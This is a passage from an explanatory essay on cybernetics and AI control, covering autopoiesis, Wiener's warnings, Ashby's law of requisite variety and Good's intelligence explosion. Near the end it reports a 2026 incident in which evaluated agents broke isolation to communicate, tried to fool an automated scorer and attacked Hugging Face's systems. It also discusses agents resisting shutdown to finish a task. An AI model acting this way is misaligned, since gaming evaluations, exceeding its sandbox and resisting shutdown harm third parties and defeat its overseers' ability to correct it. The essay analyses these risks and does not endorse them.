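The first clause of the definition covers destruction as well as production. In a cell, enzymes turn food into amino acids, fats and the building blocks of DNA, and other enzymes break down molecules the cell no longer needs. The definition also identifies the cell with the network of processes rather than with any particular set of molecules, so a cell can replace nearly all its molecules and still be the same cell.

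The second clause requires the products to keep the production going. Many of a cell's proteins last only hours or days, and ribosomes make new ones, including the enzymes that process food and the proteins in the ribosomes themselves. The cell therefore makes all the parts that do its work.

The third clause concerns the boundary. Enzymes inside the cell make the fats that form its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. The membrane decays if production stops, and production stops if the membrane breaks open, because the enzymes drift apart.

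A cell still needs food and energy from outside, so autopoiesis differs from the complete closure that NASA's lunar engineers had in mind, which included materials and energy. A cell can import every atom it contains, as long as it makes those atoms into its own parts.

A car factory fails the second clause because the cars it makes don't rebuild the factory. Maturana and Varela called such a machine *allopoietic*, meaning that it produces something other than itself. NASA's planned Moon factory is a harder case, because it would satisfy the first two clauses if it used its output to replace every part that wore out. But its edge would just be where the paving stopped, and its machines wouldn't depend on that edge the way enzymes depend on a membrane.

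A copied file fails all three. It is only a pattern on a disk, and the operating system does the copying. A running program comes a little closer, since it has processes of its own and can rewrite its data. But it can't make the memory it occupies or replace a burnt-out chip, and it relies on the operating system to keep it separate from other programs.

A system can produce itself without being able to copy itself, and the reverse is also true. A mule rebuilds its tissues all its life but is almost always sterile. Von Neumann's machine copies itself but doesn't produce itself, because it never repairs or replaces its own parts.

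Maturana and Varela would have denied that von Neumann's machine reproduces itself. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Reproduction* cites their view that only autopoietic systems can do so, because the process that makes the offspring has to be linked to the process by which the parent makes itself. It also cites Klaus Krippendorff, a communication theorist, who preferred the word "self-copying" even for organisms, since the offspring consists of different matter from the parent.

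A dividing cell passes on part of its own membrane and machinery, while copying a file passes on only a pattern. This difference is physical, although some of the dispute over producing and copying oneself is only about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that the physical side of reproduction has regained prominence over accounts based on information.

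### The 1974 computer model

Varela, Maturana and the computer scientist Ricardo Uribe published a simple model of autopoiesis in 1974. It runs on a two-dimensional grid with three kinds of particle: substrate, catalyst and links. Two substrate particles next to a catalyst can combine into a link. Links can bond to one another, with at most two bonds each, to form chains. A link can also break down into two substrate particles.

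The particles move randomly until bonding fixes the links in place. Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and loose links cannot.

Suppose the run starts with one catalyst surrounded by substrate. Links build up around the catalyst and bond into chains, and a chain may eventually close into a ring around the catalyst, forming a membrane. Substrate keeps drifting in through the membrane, so the catalyst keeps making links. The membrane traps these links inside, so when one of its own links breaks down, a loose one can drift into the gap and bond there.

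McMullin and Varela's 1997 paper *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* describes their attempt to program the model again. When they followed the published rules, the membrane did not repair itself reliably, because the loose links inside it bonded to one another and could no longer move to a gap. The original program had another rule, not mentioned in the 1974 paper, that prevented loose links from bonding with each other while they were next to an intact stretch of chain. With that rule restored, enough links stayed loose to repair the membrane.

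The finding changes what the model demonstrates, though it doesn't refute the model. Production, bonding and decay alone were not enough for lasting self-production, so the programmers had to add a rule that suited the purpose. The network also never makes its catalyst. Maturana and Varela's criteria allowed a component that the system doesn't make if it is permanent and necessary for making the others, but a real cell has no such permanent part.

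The grid leaves out most of the physical difficulties too. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* lists some that even a very primitive cell would have faced. Its membrane would have had to let some molecules through and stop others, it would have needed a source of energy, and water flowing in or out by osmosis would have changed the concentrations inside. The thesis argues that membrane, chemistry and genetic material probably had to develop together, because parts that arose separately would have been unlikely to work together. This gives some support to Maturana and Varela's emphasis on the whole cell, although the argument comes from models of what early cells might have been like.

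### The observer and Rosen's loop

Autopoiesis was closely connected with second-order cybernetics, which extends the subject to the people who study it. Margaret Mead, a veteran of the Macy meetings, asked cyberneticians in 1967 to apply their ideas to their own society. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who had edited the Macy proceedings, later distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. An engineer who studies a thermostat can treat its setting as a fact about the device. A second-order cybernetician would add that somebody chose to treat the thermostat, the furnace and the room as one system and to call 20 degrees its goal. Maturana insisted that every statement comes from an observer. This is useful to remember when a system's boundary is arbitrary, but it doesn't make all boundaries arbitrary, since a punctured cell dies regardless of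 how an observer describes it.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen reached a similar picture of the cell more mathematically, in work he began in the 1950s and summed up in *Life Itself* (1991). He used Aristotle's term *efficient cause* for whatever does the making, as opposed to the materials. Let f be the cell's metabolism, which turns materials a into products b, so that f(a) = b. Since f wears out, the cell needs a repair process, Φ, which makes a new f from the products, so that Φ(b) = f. Φ must be renewed too, by a further process β, so that β(f) = Φ. Rosen avoided an infinite regress by showing that, under certain conditions, b can serve as β, which closes the loop. He called a system closed to efficient causation if everything that does the making inside it is also made inside it, and he held that all organisms, and only organisms, are closed in this way. He also concluded that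 no computer could fully simulate such a system, but this is in serious doubt because Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable version of the loop in 2009.

### Whose goals?

Kolmogorov's question about machines with desires has divided later researchers. Some hold that only a self-producing system can have goals of its own. They often give the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself and will fall apart without food, so sugar is good for it whether or not anybody is watching. By contrast, a thermostat is equally intact at 18 degrees and at 20, so the temperature matters only to the householder.

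In the 1970s, Maturana and Varela wrote that living systems have no purposes, and that purposes belong to an observer's description of them. Varela later changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* (2002) he and Andreas Weber argued that self-production gives organisms real purposes.

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who shares much of this outlook, found a gap in the argument. A system is either autopoietic or not, so a hungry bacterium is just as autopoietic as a well-fed one. Autopoiesis alone therefore doesn't explain why the bacterium should swim towards food before it starves. Di Paolo added a requirement, adaptivity, which is the organism's ability to detect that its condition is getting worse and do something about it. This fills the gap, but adaptivity is very like feedback, on which the 1943 paper based its definition of purpose.

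A target-seeking torpedo meets the 1943 definition, although it can't repair any of its own parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set an even looser standard, arguing that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it has them is a reliable way to predict what it will do.

Some organisms' behavior is evidence against a very close link between goals and self-production. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies as a result, and a hunger striker refuses food on purpose. A defender of the link can reply that such goals first arose only in living things. That may be true, but then self-production explains where goals came from, not which goals a particular system can pursue now.

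People also mean different things by a system's "own" goal. They may mean that the goal originated in the system, that the system has something to lose, or that the goal controls what the system does. The torpedo's goal is its own only in the last sense, but that is enough to predict where the torpedo will go.

### Applying the test to AI

In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) compare agents built on large language models with artificial life. They define autonomy as the degree to which a system can govern itself without direct outside control, based on factors such as its own objectives and history. They write that, on a permissive reading, most of these agents are autonomous because they have some control over how they act.

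The researchers treat self-sustainability as a more demanding condition. It requires a system to manage the flow of matter and energy that keeps it going, which they say people often consider out of reach for digital agents. They add that a language model does nothing until something calls it. In an agent, a surrounding program keeps calling the model, but neither the program nor the model maintains the computer they run on.

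Nisioti and colleagues call a system *autotelic* if it can learn to generate and choose goals and then pursue them. Their definition doesn't mention self-sustainability, so an autotelic system could in principle set its own goals without maintaining its own body. They also regard properties like autonomy as dependent on the observer, which is close to the position of second-order cybernetics.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros judged language models by three conditions for being an autonomous agent: the system must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with the world. They found that language models fail the first two and partly fail the third. They described ChatGPT as something like a library that talks, which can carry out purposeful tasks but has no purposes of its own.

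In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argued that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm's goals are set by someone else. He thought current methods were extremely unlikely to give machines true agency, and wanted discussion of AI's dangers to focus on narrow tools instead.

Self-production is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. People can lose control of a machine that has never made any of its own parts, such as a torpedo that turns back on the ship that fired it. Viruses cause pandemics even though they are not autopoietic, since they have no metabolism and depend on cells to make every new particle. A houseplant is autopoietic but harmless. Jaeger may be right that a language model has no stake in anything, but we can infer little from that about how dangerous it could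 be.

An AI system that fails the test depends on chips, electricity and repairs from outside. People can therefore stop it if they know where it is running and can accept the consequences of turning those computers off. This would be easy for a program on one laboratory server, but much harder if the program had spread to computers that hospitals and banks also relied on, even though spreading would not make it any more self-producing.

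Jaeger's argument counts against the idea that a machine would resist being turned off because it has a built-in need to survive, as organisms do. It doesn't rule out resistance for other reasons. For example, an agent may act to stay running because it can't otherwise finish a task it was given.

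## Why did Norbert Wiener expect machines to escape control?

Wiener worried about a machine that does exactly what somebody set it to do, by a method nobody foresaw, before anybody can stop it. He thought a machine could become dangerous without having any wish, even to survive.

Wiener took years to reach this view. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his 1950 book for general readers, he compared a learning machine to a djinnee, the spirit in the bottle of the *Arabian Nights*. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the passage in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Wiener warned that such a machine will "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made". But most of the alarm in his book is about people, especially rulers who might use a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, to manage everyone else. In a paper from about 1952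 he was calmer, writing that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not through any will of their own.

Wiener made his fullest case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. He disputed the popular argument that only what somebody puts into a machine can come out of it, so people will always control the machines they make. Many people had used this argument to dismiss the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take over.

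Wiener's argument combines four claims. Learning machines find strategies that their makers did not foresee. They act faster than people can judge their actions. They pursue the purpose somebody gave them, which may not be what that person intended. No servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others, and none is enough by itself to establish his conclusion.

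### Strategies nobody foresaw

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described a system as turning incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule. He said the system learns if it changes that rule to do better by some measure of performance, which in a game is winning.

Wiener's main example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting the weights it used to score its moves. Suppose it counts 5 points for a captured piece and 1 point for each square of mobility. A capture that costs three squares of mobility scores 5 − 3 = 2, and a quiet move that gains one square scores 1, so the program captures. If past games lead it to raise the weight on mobility to 2, the capture scores 5 − 6 = −1 and the quiet move scores 2, so the program now chooses the quiet move, although nobody instructed it to.

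In a 1959 paper, Samuel reported that the program learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors, but had not specified the right weight for each factor, or even whether it was good or bad. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

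Samuel's checkers program is weaker evidence of machines escaping control than Wiener suggested. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who described an early version as a respectable player that could easily beat novices, so beating its programmer was not a great achievement. Wiener also confused two meanings of control. Samuel couldn't dictate the program's moves, but he could switch off the computer whenever he liked, and the program could only make legal checkers moves. Anyone who builds a learning machine intends to give up the kind of control Samuel lost, because a program that made only the moves he would have chosen could not play better than he did.

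Surprises are harmless when the designer has fixed everything the machine can do, as in checkers. They matter more as the range of possible actions grows. Wiener made a stronger point when he added that designers who program machines this way do not effectively understand many of the steps by which the machines reach their conclusions. Samuel could at least print and read his short list of weights, but nobody can do anything comparable with the billions of weights in a present-day AI model.

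### Too fast to judge

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they make eventually, but the danger is that they will understand it too late. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake. The driver is far more intelligent than the car, but understands the problem too late to stop. A machine can therefore act too fast for people to control even if it is less intelligent than they are, and Wiener expected the brain to remain better at some higher levels of reasoning for a long time.

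Wiener didn't think an off switch was enough, because someone also has to know when to press it. Patients with locomotor ataxia have the same trouble. Their muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but they can't stand up because they get no sense of where their legs are. Losing that information disables them as thoroughly as paralysis would.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory made 12,000 bottles a day and sold 10,000, it would have 360,000 unsold bottles after 180 days. An owner who counted the stock every week would have seen the surplus when it was 14,000.

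Everything in that factory happens slowly enough for a person to follow, but the owner checked too seldom. The risk therefore depends on how quickly harm builds up compared with how often somebody checks. For slow processes, engineers can often fix the problem by checking more often. That doesn't work if the harm is complete before the first check, which is why Wiener's other main example was nuclear war.

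### What people ask for and what they mean

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won under the rules but destroyed the country.

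Suppose the rules give one point for each enemy missile base destroyed. A plan that destroys 90 bases and loses 10 of the country's own cities scores 90. A plan that destroys 40 bases and loses no cities scores 40, so the machine learns to choose the first. The designers can correct this by deducting 10 points for each city lost, which changes the scores to −10 and 40. But they have to think of this beforehand, along with fallout, famine and everything else they care about.

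The same thing happens in the stories Wiener liked to cite. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy uses magic to make a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener's lesson was that if people can't interfere with a machine once they have started it, they need to be sure its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

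This is the best part of his argument, because it requires no claim about what machines are like inside. The stories aren't evidence, since an author can make any wish end badly. The war game is more persuasive because it explains where the gap comes from. Real war is too rare or too dangerous to practise on, so people train the machine on a substitute that leaves things out. Still, Wiener's warning applies only when people can't interfere. A programmer who can stop a program, look at the first bad results and change the instructions doesn't need to get the purpose right the first time.

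### Intelligence and obedience

Wiener compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and completely subservient, and Wiener argued that these wishes conflict. He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved by duller Romans ended up running their masters' affairs.

The comparison assumes that a machine has interests of its own, which it may lack. The Greek's interests gave him a reason to manage his master, and his intelligence only gave him the means. A chess program is more intelligent than its owner at chess, but it doesn't try to manage its owner.

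Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the slave's resentment. People consult an expert because the expert can decide things they can't. A patient who hires a surgeon gives up control over each cut, and the better the surgeon is, the less sense it makes for the patient to direct the operation. Intelligence therefore conflicts with detailed direction, but it needn't conflict with a simple order to stop. A surgeon can obey that order unless they think stopping halfway would defeat the purpose of the operation. A machine built to complete a task might stop less readily for a similar reason, but that depends on how its designers have built it, and Wiener gave no argument that they must fail to make it stop when ordered.

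In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener put the problem in religious terms. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a game against God for human souls, although God made the Devil. The game is a sham if God is strictly omnipotent, but if it is real, a creator can lose to his own creature. Wiener considered the inventor of a game-playing machine a creator of this limited kind, and Samuel had already lost to his own checkers program. His loss shows that people don't necessarily stay ahead of a machine because they made it, although losing at checkers is very different from losing control.

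Wiener thought such machines might still help us, and he didn't recommend giving up on them. But in a passage from the same book, quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that their help would come with "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". He expected the future to be more demanding, rather than one where people could lie in a hammock while robots waited on them.

### Samuel's refutation

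Samuel, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, about four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes the main part of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

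This is a good answer to anyone who fears that a computer will become conscious and start wanting things. It also rightly holds companies responsible for their harmful programs, since they can't excuse the harm by saying that the program decided. Wiener's 1952 remark about human stupidity shows that he would have agreed at least about responsibility.

But Samuel's answer doesn't address the war game. That machine does its damage by following its instructions, so it doesn't need a will. A programmer can also write rules without knowing what they will produce. For example, a few lines of code can find the millionth prime number even if the programmer has no idea that it is 15,485,863. Samuel's checkers program is an even better example, since he wrote the procedure for setting its weights precisely because he didn't know what they should be.

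The choice he offered between magic and an illusory will is also too narrow. Kolmogorov thought that machines could in principle have desires without any magic. Many philosophers hold that people can have a will even if physical causes determine everything they do.

Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions contains the most important point. George Price, later known for his work on evolution, had already illustrated it in "The Maker of Computing Machines", a short story published in the magazine *Computers and Automation* in 1957. In *From Idea to Reality*'s summary, an inventor wants his robots to be kind and cooperative but can't turn those qualities into explicit goals. He gives them simple goals instead, such as finding fuel and keeping themselves in repair, along with a way of working out more complicated goals from experience, and they learn to torture and kill one another.

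The story fits Samuel's description completely, because the inventor either gave the robots each goal or gave them the method they used to derive it. The killing might start because a second robot competes for fuel and is full of spare parts. The story is fiction and doesn't show that real machines would behave like this, but it does show that a programmer may not approve of a goal just because it is "subsidiary".

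Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In his 1981 draft comments on Wiener's 1952 paper, he described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster were fair evidence about the computers of that time, few of which did much without human supervision. Samuel also observed that Wiener had underestimated how far computers would improve and would have been even more worried if he had foreseen the new chips.

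### Pinker's objection

Pinker admires Wiener's account of purpose as feedback but rejects his warnings about machines, and similar later ones, for two main reasons.

Pinker argues that people confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate rivals because their brains were shaped by natural selection, which is competitive. An intelligent machine without that history has no reason to want power. This argument counts against Wiener's example of the clever slave, but not against his war game, in which the machine's only goal is to score points.

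Pinker also objects to the war game and the monkey's paw. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its instructions meant. He thinks weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so nobody could build an intelligent machine that lacked these abilities.

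Pinker is right that understanding tends to come with capability. Current language models usually understand what a request means, and a machine that took every request as literally as the monkey's paw would be a poor assistant. But knowing what someone wants is different from wanting to do it. A con artist understands what his victim wants and uses that knowledge to steal from him. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals supports this. If intelligence doesn't give a machine a desire for power, it doesn't give it a desire to do what its makers meant either. People have to build in that desire, which was the problem Wiener raised.

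Pinker also trusts institutions. Engineers test and adjust new technology, and governments use accident statistics to write safety rules. He notes that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the early twentieth century. Wiener wanted society to have this kind of feedback, and it is a serious reason to expect that people will catch most failures. But it relied on accidents that were frequent, visible and small enough for society to survive and learn from, so it is less reassuring about failures that are hard to see or can't be undone.

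In 2019 Pinker added that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab, and that an AI without human help would be a brain in a vat. Since then developers have given AI agents command lines and network connections, so that description no longer fits many of these systems.

### The law of requisite variety

Wiener gave examples of people failing to keep up with machines, but he didn't prove a theorem. In his 1956 textbook, Ashby proved the law of requisite variety, which sets a limit on any regulator, whether it's a thermostat or a government. Variety is his term for the number of distinct states that something can take.

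Imagine a table. A disturbance picks the row, the regulator sees it and picks the column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Here is a case with four disturbances and two responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | a | b |
| Disturbance 2 | b | a |
| Disturbance 3 | c | d |
| Disturbance 4 | d | c |

The regulator can get outcome a from either of the first two disturbances and outcome c from either of the other two. No choice of responses can reduce the outcomes to fewer than two.

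The law depends on a condition, which this table meets: no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator makes the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes. When that holds,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose there are 1,000 disturbances and the regulator has 10 responses. It must use at least one response for 100 or more disturbances. Since different disturbances met with the same response produce different outcomes, there will be at least 100 outcomes. The regulator would need 1,000 responses to keep the outcome the same every time.

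People often measure variety in bits by taking base-2 logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. The disturbances have about 9.97 bits of variety and the responses about 3.32, which leaves at least 6.64 bits, or 100 outcomes again.

If we apply the law to AI, a machine's possible actions are the disturbances and people's interventions are the responses. This doesn't prove that a machine with more possible actions than people have interventions must escape their control, because the law's condition may not hold. An off switch is one response that can turn all 1,000 actions into the same outcome, a stopped machine. More generally, if a response can produce the same outcome for as many as k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 1,000 ÷ (10 × k), and with k = 100 a single outcome is possible.

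But the switch has to work in time, which is another form of Wiener's point about speed. If a machine has already transferred money or deleted a file when somebody stops it, the outcomes differ depending on what it did first, and the condition may hold again.

The law also deals only with how many different outcomes there are, not with which are bad. They may all be acceptable, just as a teacher who sets an essay is happy to get thirty different ones. Variety also isn't the same as ability, so the law proves nothing about greater intelligence as such. A beginner and a grandmaster in the same chess position have exactly the same legal moves, and the law can't be used to predict which of them will win.

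It does rule out relying on a handful of interventions when each kind of misbehaviour needs its own correction. Overseers in that position must either limit the machine's possible actions or add interventions. If designers cut the 1,000 possible actions to 50, 10 responses might leave only five outcomes. The overseers also need enough information to choose between their responses. Someone who has 1,000 possible interventions but only 10 kinds of alarm, and always answers the same alarm in the same way, can use at most 10 of them. Wiener's patient with ataxia has much the same problem.

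### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 offers a test of Wiener's argument. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to evaluate how well its agents could break into software. During the evaluation, agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in the attack.

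The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which they already had a way to produce. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers as well, and to fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Many had a particular reason to cheat, because some of the tasks had been made impossible by mistake. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, and the agents could have handed them in and passed.

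This looks a lot like Wiener's war game. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill and used a score as a substitute. Many agents pursued the score in a way that revealed little about their skill and harmed a third party. They didn't need a desire for power or survival to do it. A reader commenting on one investigator's personal post, originally from the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly suggested that a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is evaluating it. These would be subsidiary intentions in Samuel's sense, but that didn't make the agents safe.

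The attack is less like "The Monkey's Paw", because the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Pinker expected a capable system to understand what people meant, and on this point these agents apparently did, but that didn't stop them. He also relied on testing to catch such failures, and this one happened during a test. However, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate and let them publish their findings, which is the sort of institutional feedback he had in mind.

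Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the simple explanation that they were maximising a score. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks, to get information for the other agents. The investigators also inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning and messages, which may not fully explain why they acted. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, but they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

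Wiener's claim about speed holds up in a modified form. The agents weren't too fast to stop, but somebody had to know what they were doing first. The first message on the agents' main message board came on 8 July and the attack began on 11 July, which left days for somebody to step in. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended then.

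The amount of material made this harder. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly one every six seconds. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to review them all. The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, and they had to give much of that work to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

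## What happens if a machine can design a better machine?

Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own weights, but it could not change the procedure for adjusting them, which Samuel had written. A machine that could improve that procedure too, or design another machine with a better one, might keep getting more capable without anyone's help. How far it would get depends on how hard each new improvement is to find.

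### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) compared his time with ancient Rome. A Roman with a heavy load looked for a stronger slave, but the great gain in power came much later, when engineers learned to use the energy in fuel. Ashby thought it equally hopeless to look for an exceptionally clever leader, since tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He wrote that if a machine could amplify intelligence as much as machines already amplified a worker's muscle power, it would give a person an IQ of a million. The figure doesn't mean much, because IQ scores only rank people against one another.

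Ashby defined intelligence as the ability to select. Ideas are easy to produce, because any random process generates them. He coded an equation of 13 symbols as 73 binary digits and calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, as they bounce left and right, produce that sequence more than 100,000 times a second. A child who doodles at random will also write true equations, but he isn't a mathematician, because he writes false ones just as readily.

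Ashby answered the same objection that Wiener later faced, that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He replied that medieval engineers could have proved in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength, since a lever gives out no more work than the man puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running, because the little energy he supplies releases a lot more.

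Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides to phone one of them, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. In his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby gave the example of a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Over a year, that takes 36,500 one-bit choices between heating and cooling. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat does about 36 times as much selection in a year as its designer did. This doesn't break the law of requisite variety, because the information needed for each correction comes from the water's temperature.

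Ashby's general design couples a machine to the system that people want to change. The machine keeps making random changes until that system meets a condition the machine's designer chose, and only then comes to rest. Ashby had already built a small example, the Homeostat, which had four boxes that disturbed one another. It tried settings from a table of random numbers until four needles stayed at the centre. The table provided about 300,000 combinations, and he didn't know beforehand which would work.

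Ashby admitted that random search can take far too long. If a problem has 1,000 settings with 100 possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. But if each setting can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and they would take little more than a day. Ashby expected social and economic problems to break up into partly independent pieces in this way, though he acknowledged that nobody had adequately explored the question.

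The design also leaves the choice of goal to people. In *Intelligence Amplification*, the communication theorist Krippendorff stresses that the criterion comes from outside the machine. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. A machine searching for such a society could select one that had imprisoned every young man. Wiener's war game has the same problem. Ashby, however, saw the amplifier as a way to regain control of a civilization already "getting out of hand".

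Ashby's amplifier finds better answers than its designer could, but it doesn't design a better amplifier. In the textbook, he came close to the idea of a machine designing a better one. He described how genes build simple regulators in a baby's brain, which then use experience to build a far more capable regulator than the genes could have specified. He saw no reason to stop at two levels, and asked whether people could deliberately build a regulator with much more than human capacity.

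### Ulam's report of a conversation

Histories of the intelligence explosion often start with a sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by Ulam (1958), the mathematician who had suggested the cellular grid to von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

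The sentence is about technology and ways of life in general and doesn't mention machines that design machines. It comes right after von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in science. It is also unclear from the sentence which of the two men used the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 and said he had written it in haste and had not yet corrected it.

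In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves wildly. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches 0 from above, but approaches 0 as x approaches from below. If x can be complex, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number in any region around 0, however small. If Ulam intended the technical meaning, the phrase suggests a future that nobody can predict, rather than one in which some quantity becomes infinite.

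Von Neumann's published views fit this broader reading. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* he argued that the industrial revolution had been fairly safe as long as it could spread over more territory and larger political units, and that it was now running out of room. He called progress in control "explosive" in a passage quoted on organism.earth, but by such progress he meant better communication of information within an organism or mechanism.

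### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1951 Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave his first explanation of how that might happen.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to work better. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II. A system that improves its type II procedure is doing type II learning, and there can be further types above that. In these terms, Samuel's program did only the first type of learning.

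At the end of the lecture, Good supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and used it to design a better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, leading to either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

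Good also expected the change to be sudden, because he thought a mechanical brain would hardly be useful until it was near a "critical size". He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. People have since found many uses for AI systems that are far less capable than the machine he had in mind, so this part of his forecast looks wrong.

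Good (1965) set out the argument again in his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

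Good left several of his premises unstated. Written out in full, the argument looks something like this:

| | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. | Empirical |
| 2 | Designing machines is an intellectual activity. | Mostly a matter of definition |
| 3 | The machine will therefore be better than people at designing machines. | Follows from 1 and 2 |
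| 4 | A machine this good at design can design one better than itself. | Empirical |
| 5 | Its successors can do the same many times over, and the gains do not shrink too quickly. | Empirical |
| 6 | Each round is fast, and the machines have the chips, energy and tests they need. | Empirical |
| 7 | Somebody sets the machines to this work, and nobody stops them. | Empirical |
| 8 | An intelligence explosion will therefore occur. | Follows from 3 to 7 |

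The step from 3 to 4 is easy to miss. If people can build the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer can presumably build one at least as good. But it may not be able to build a better one, since the next improvement may be much harder than the last.

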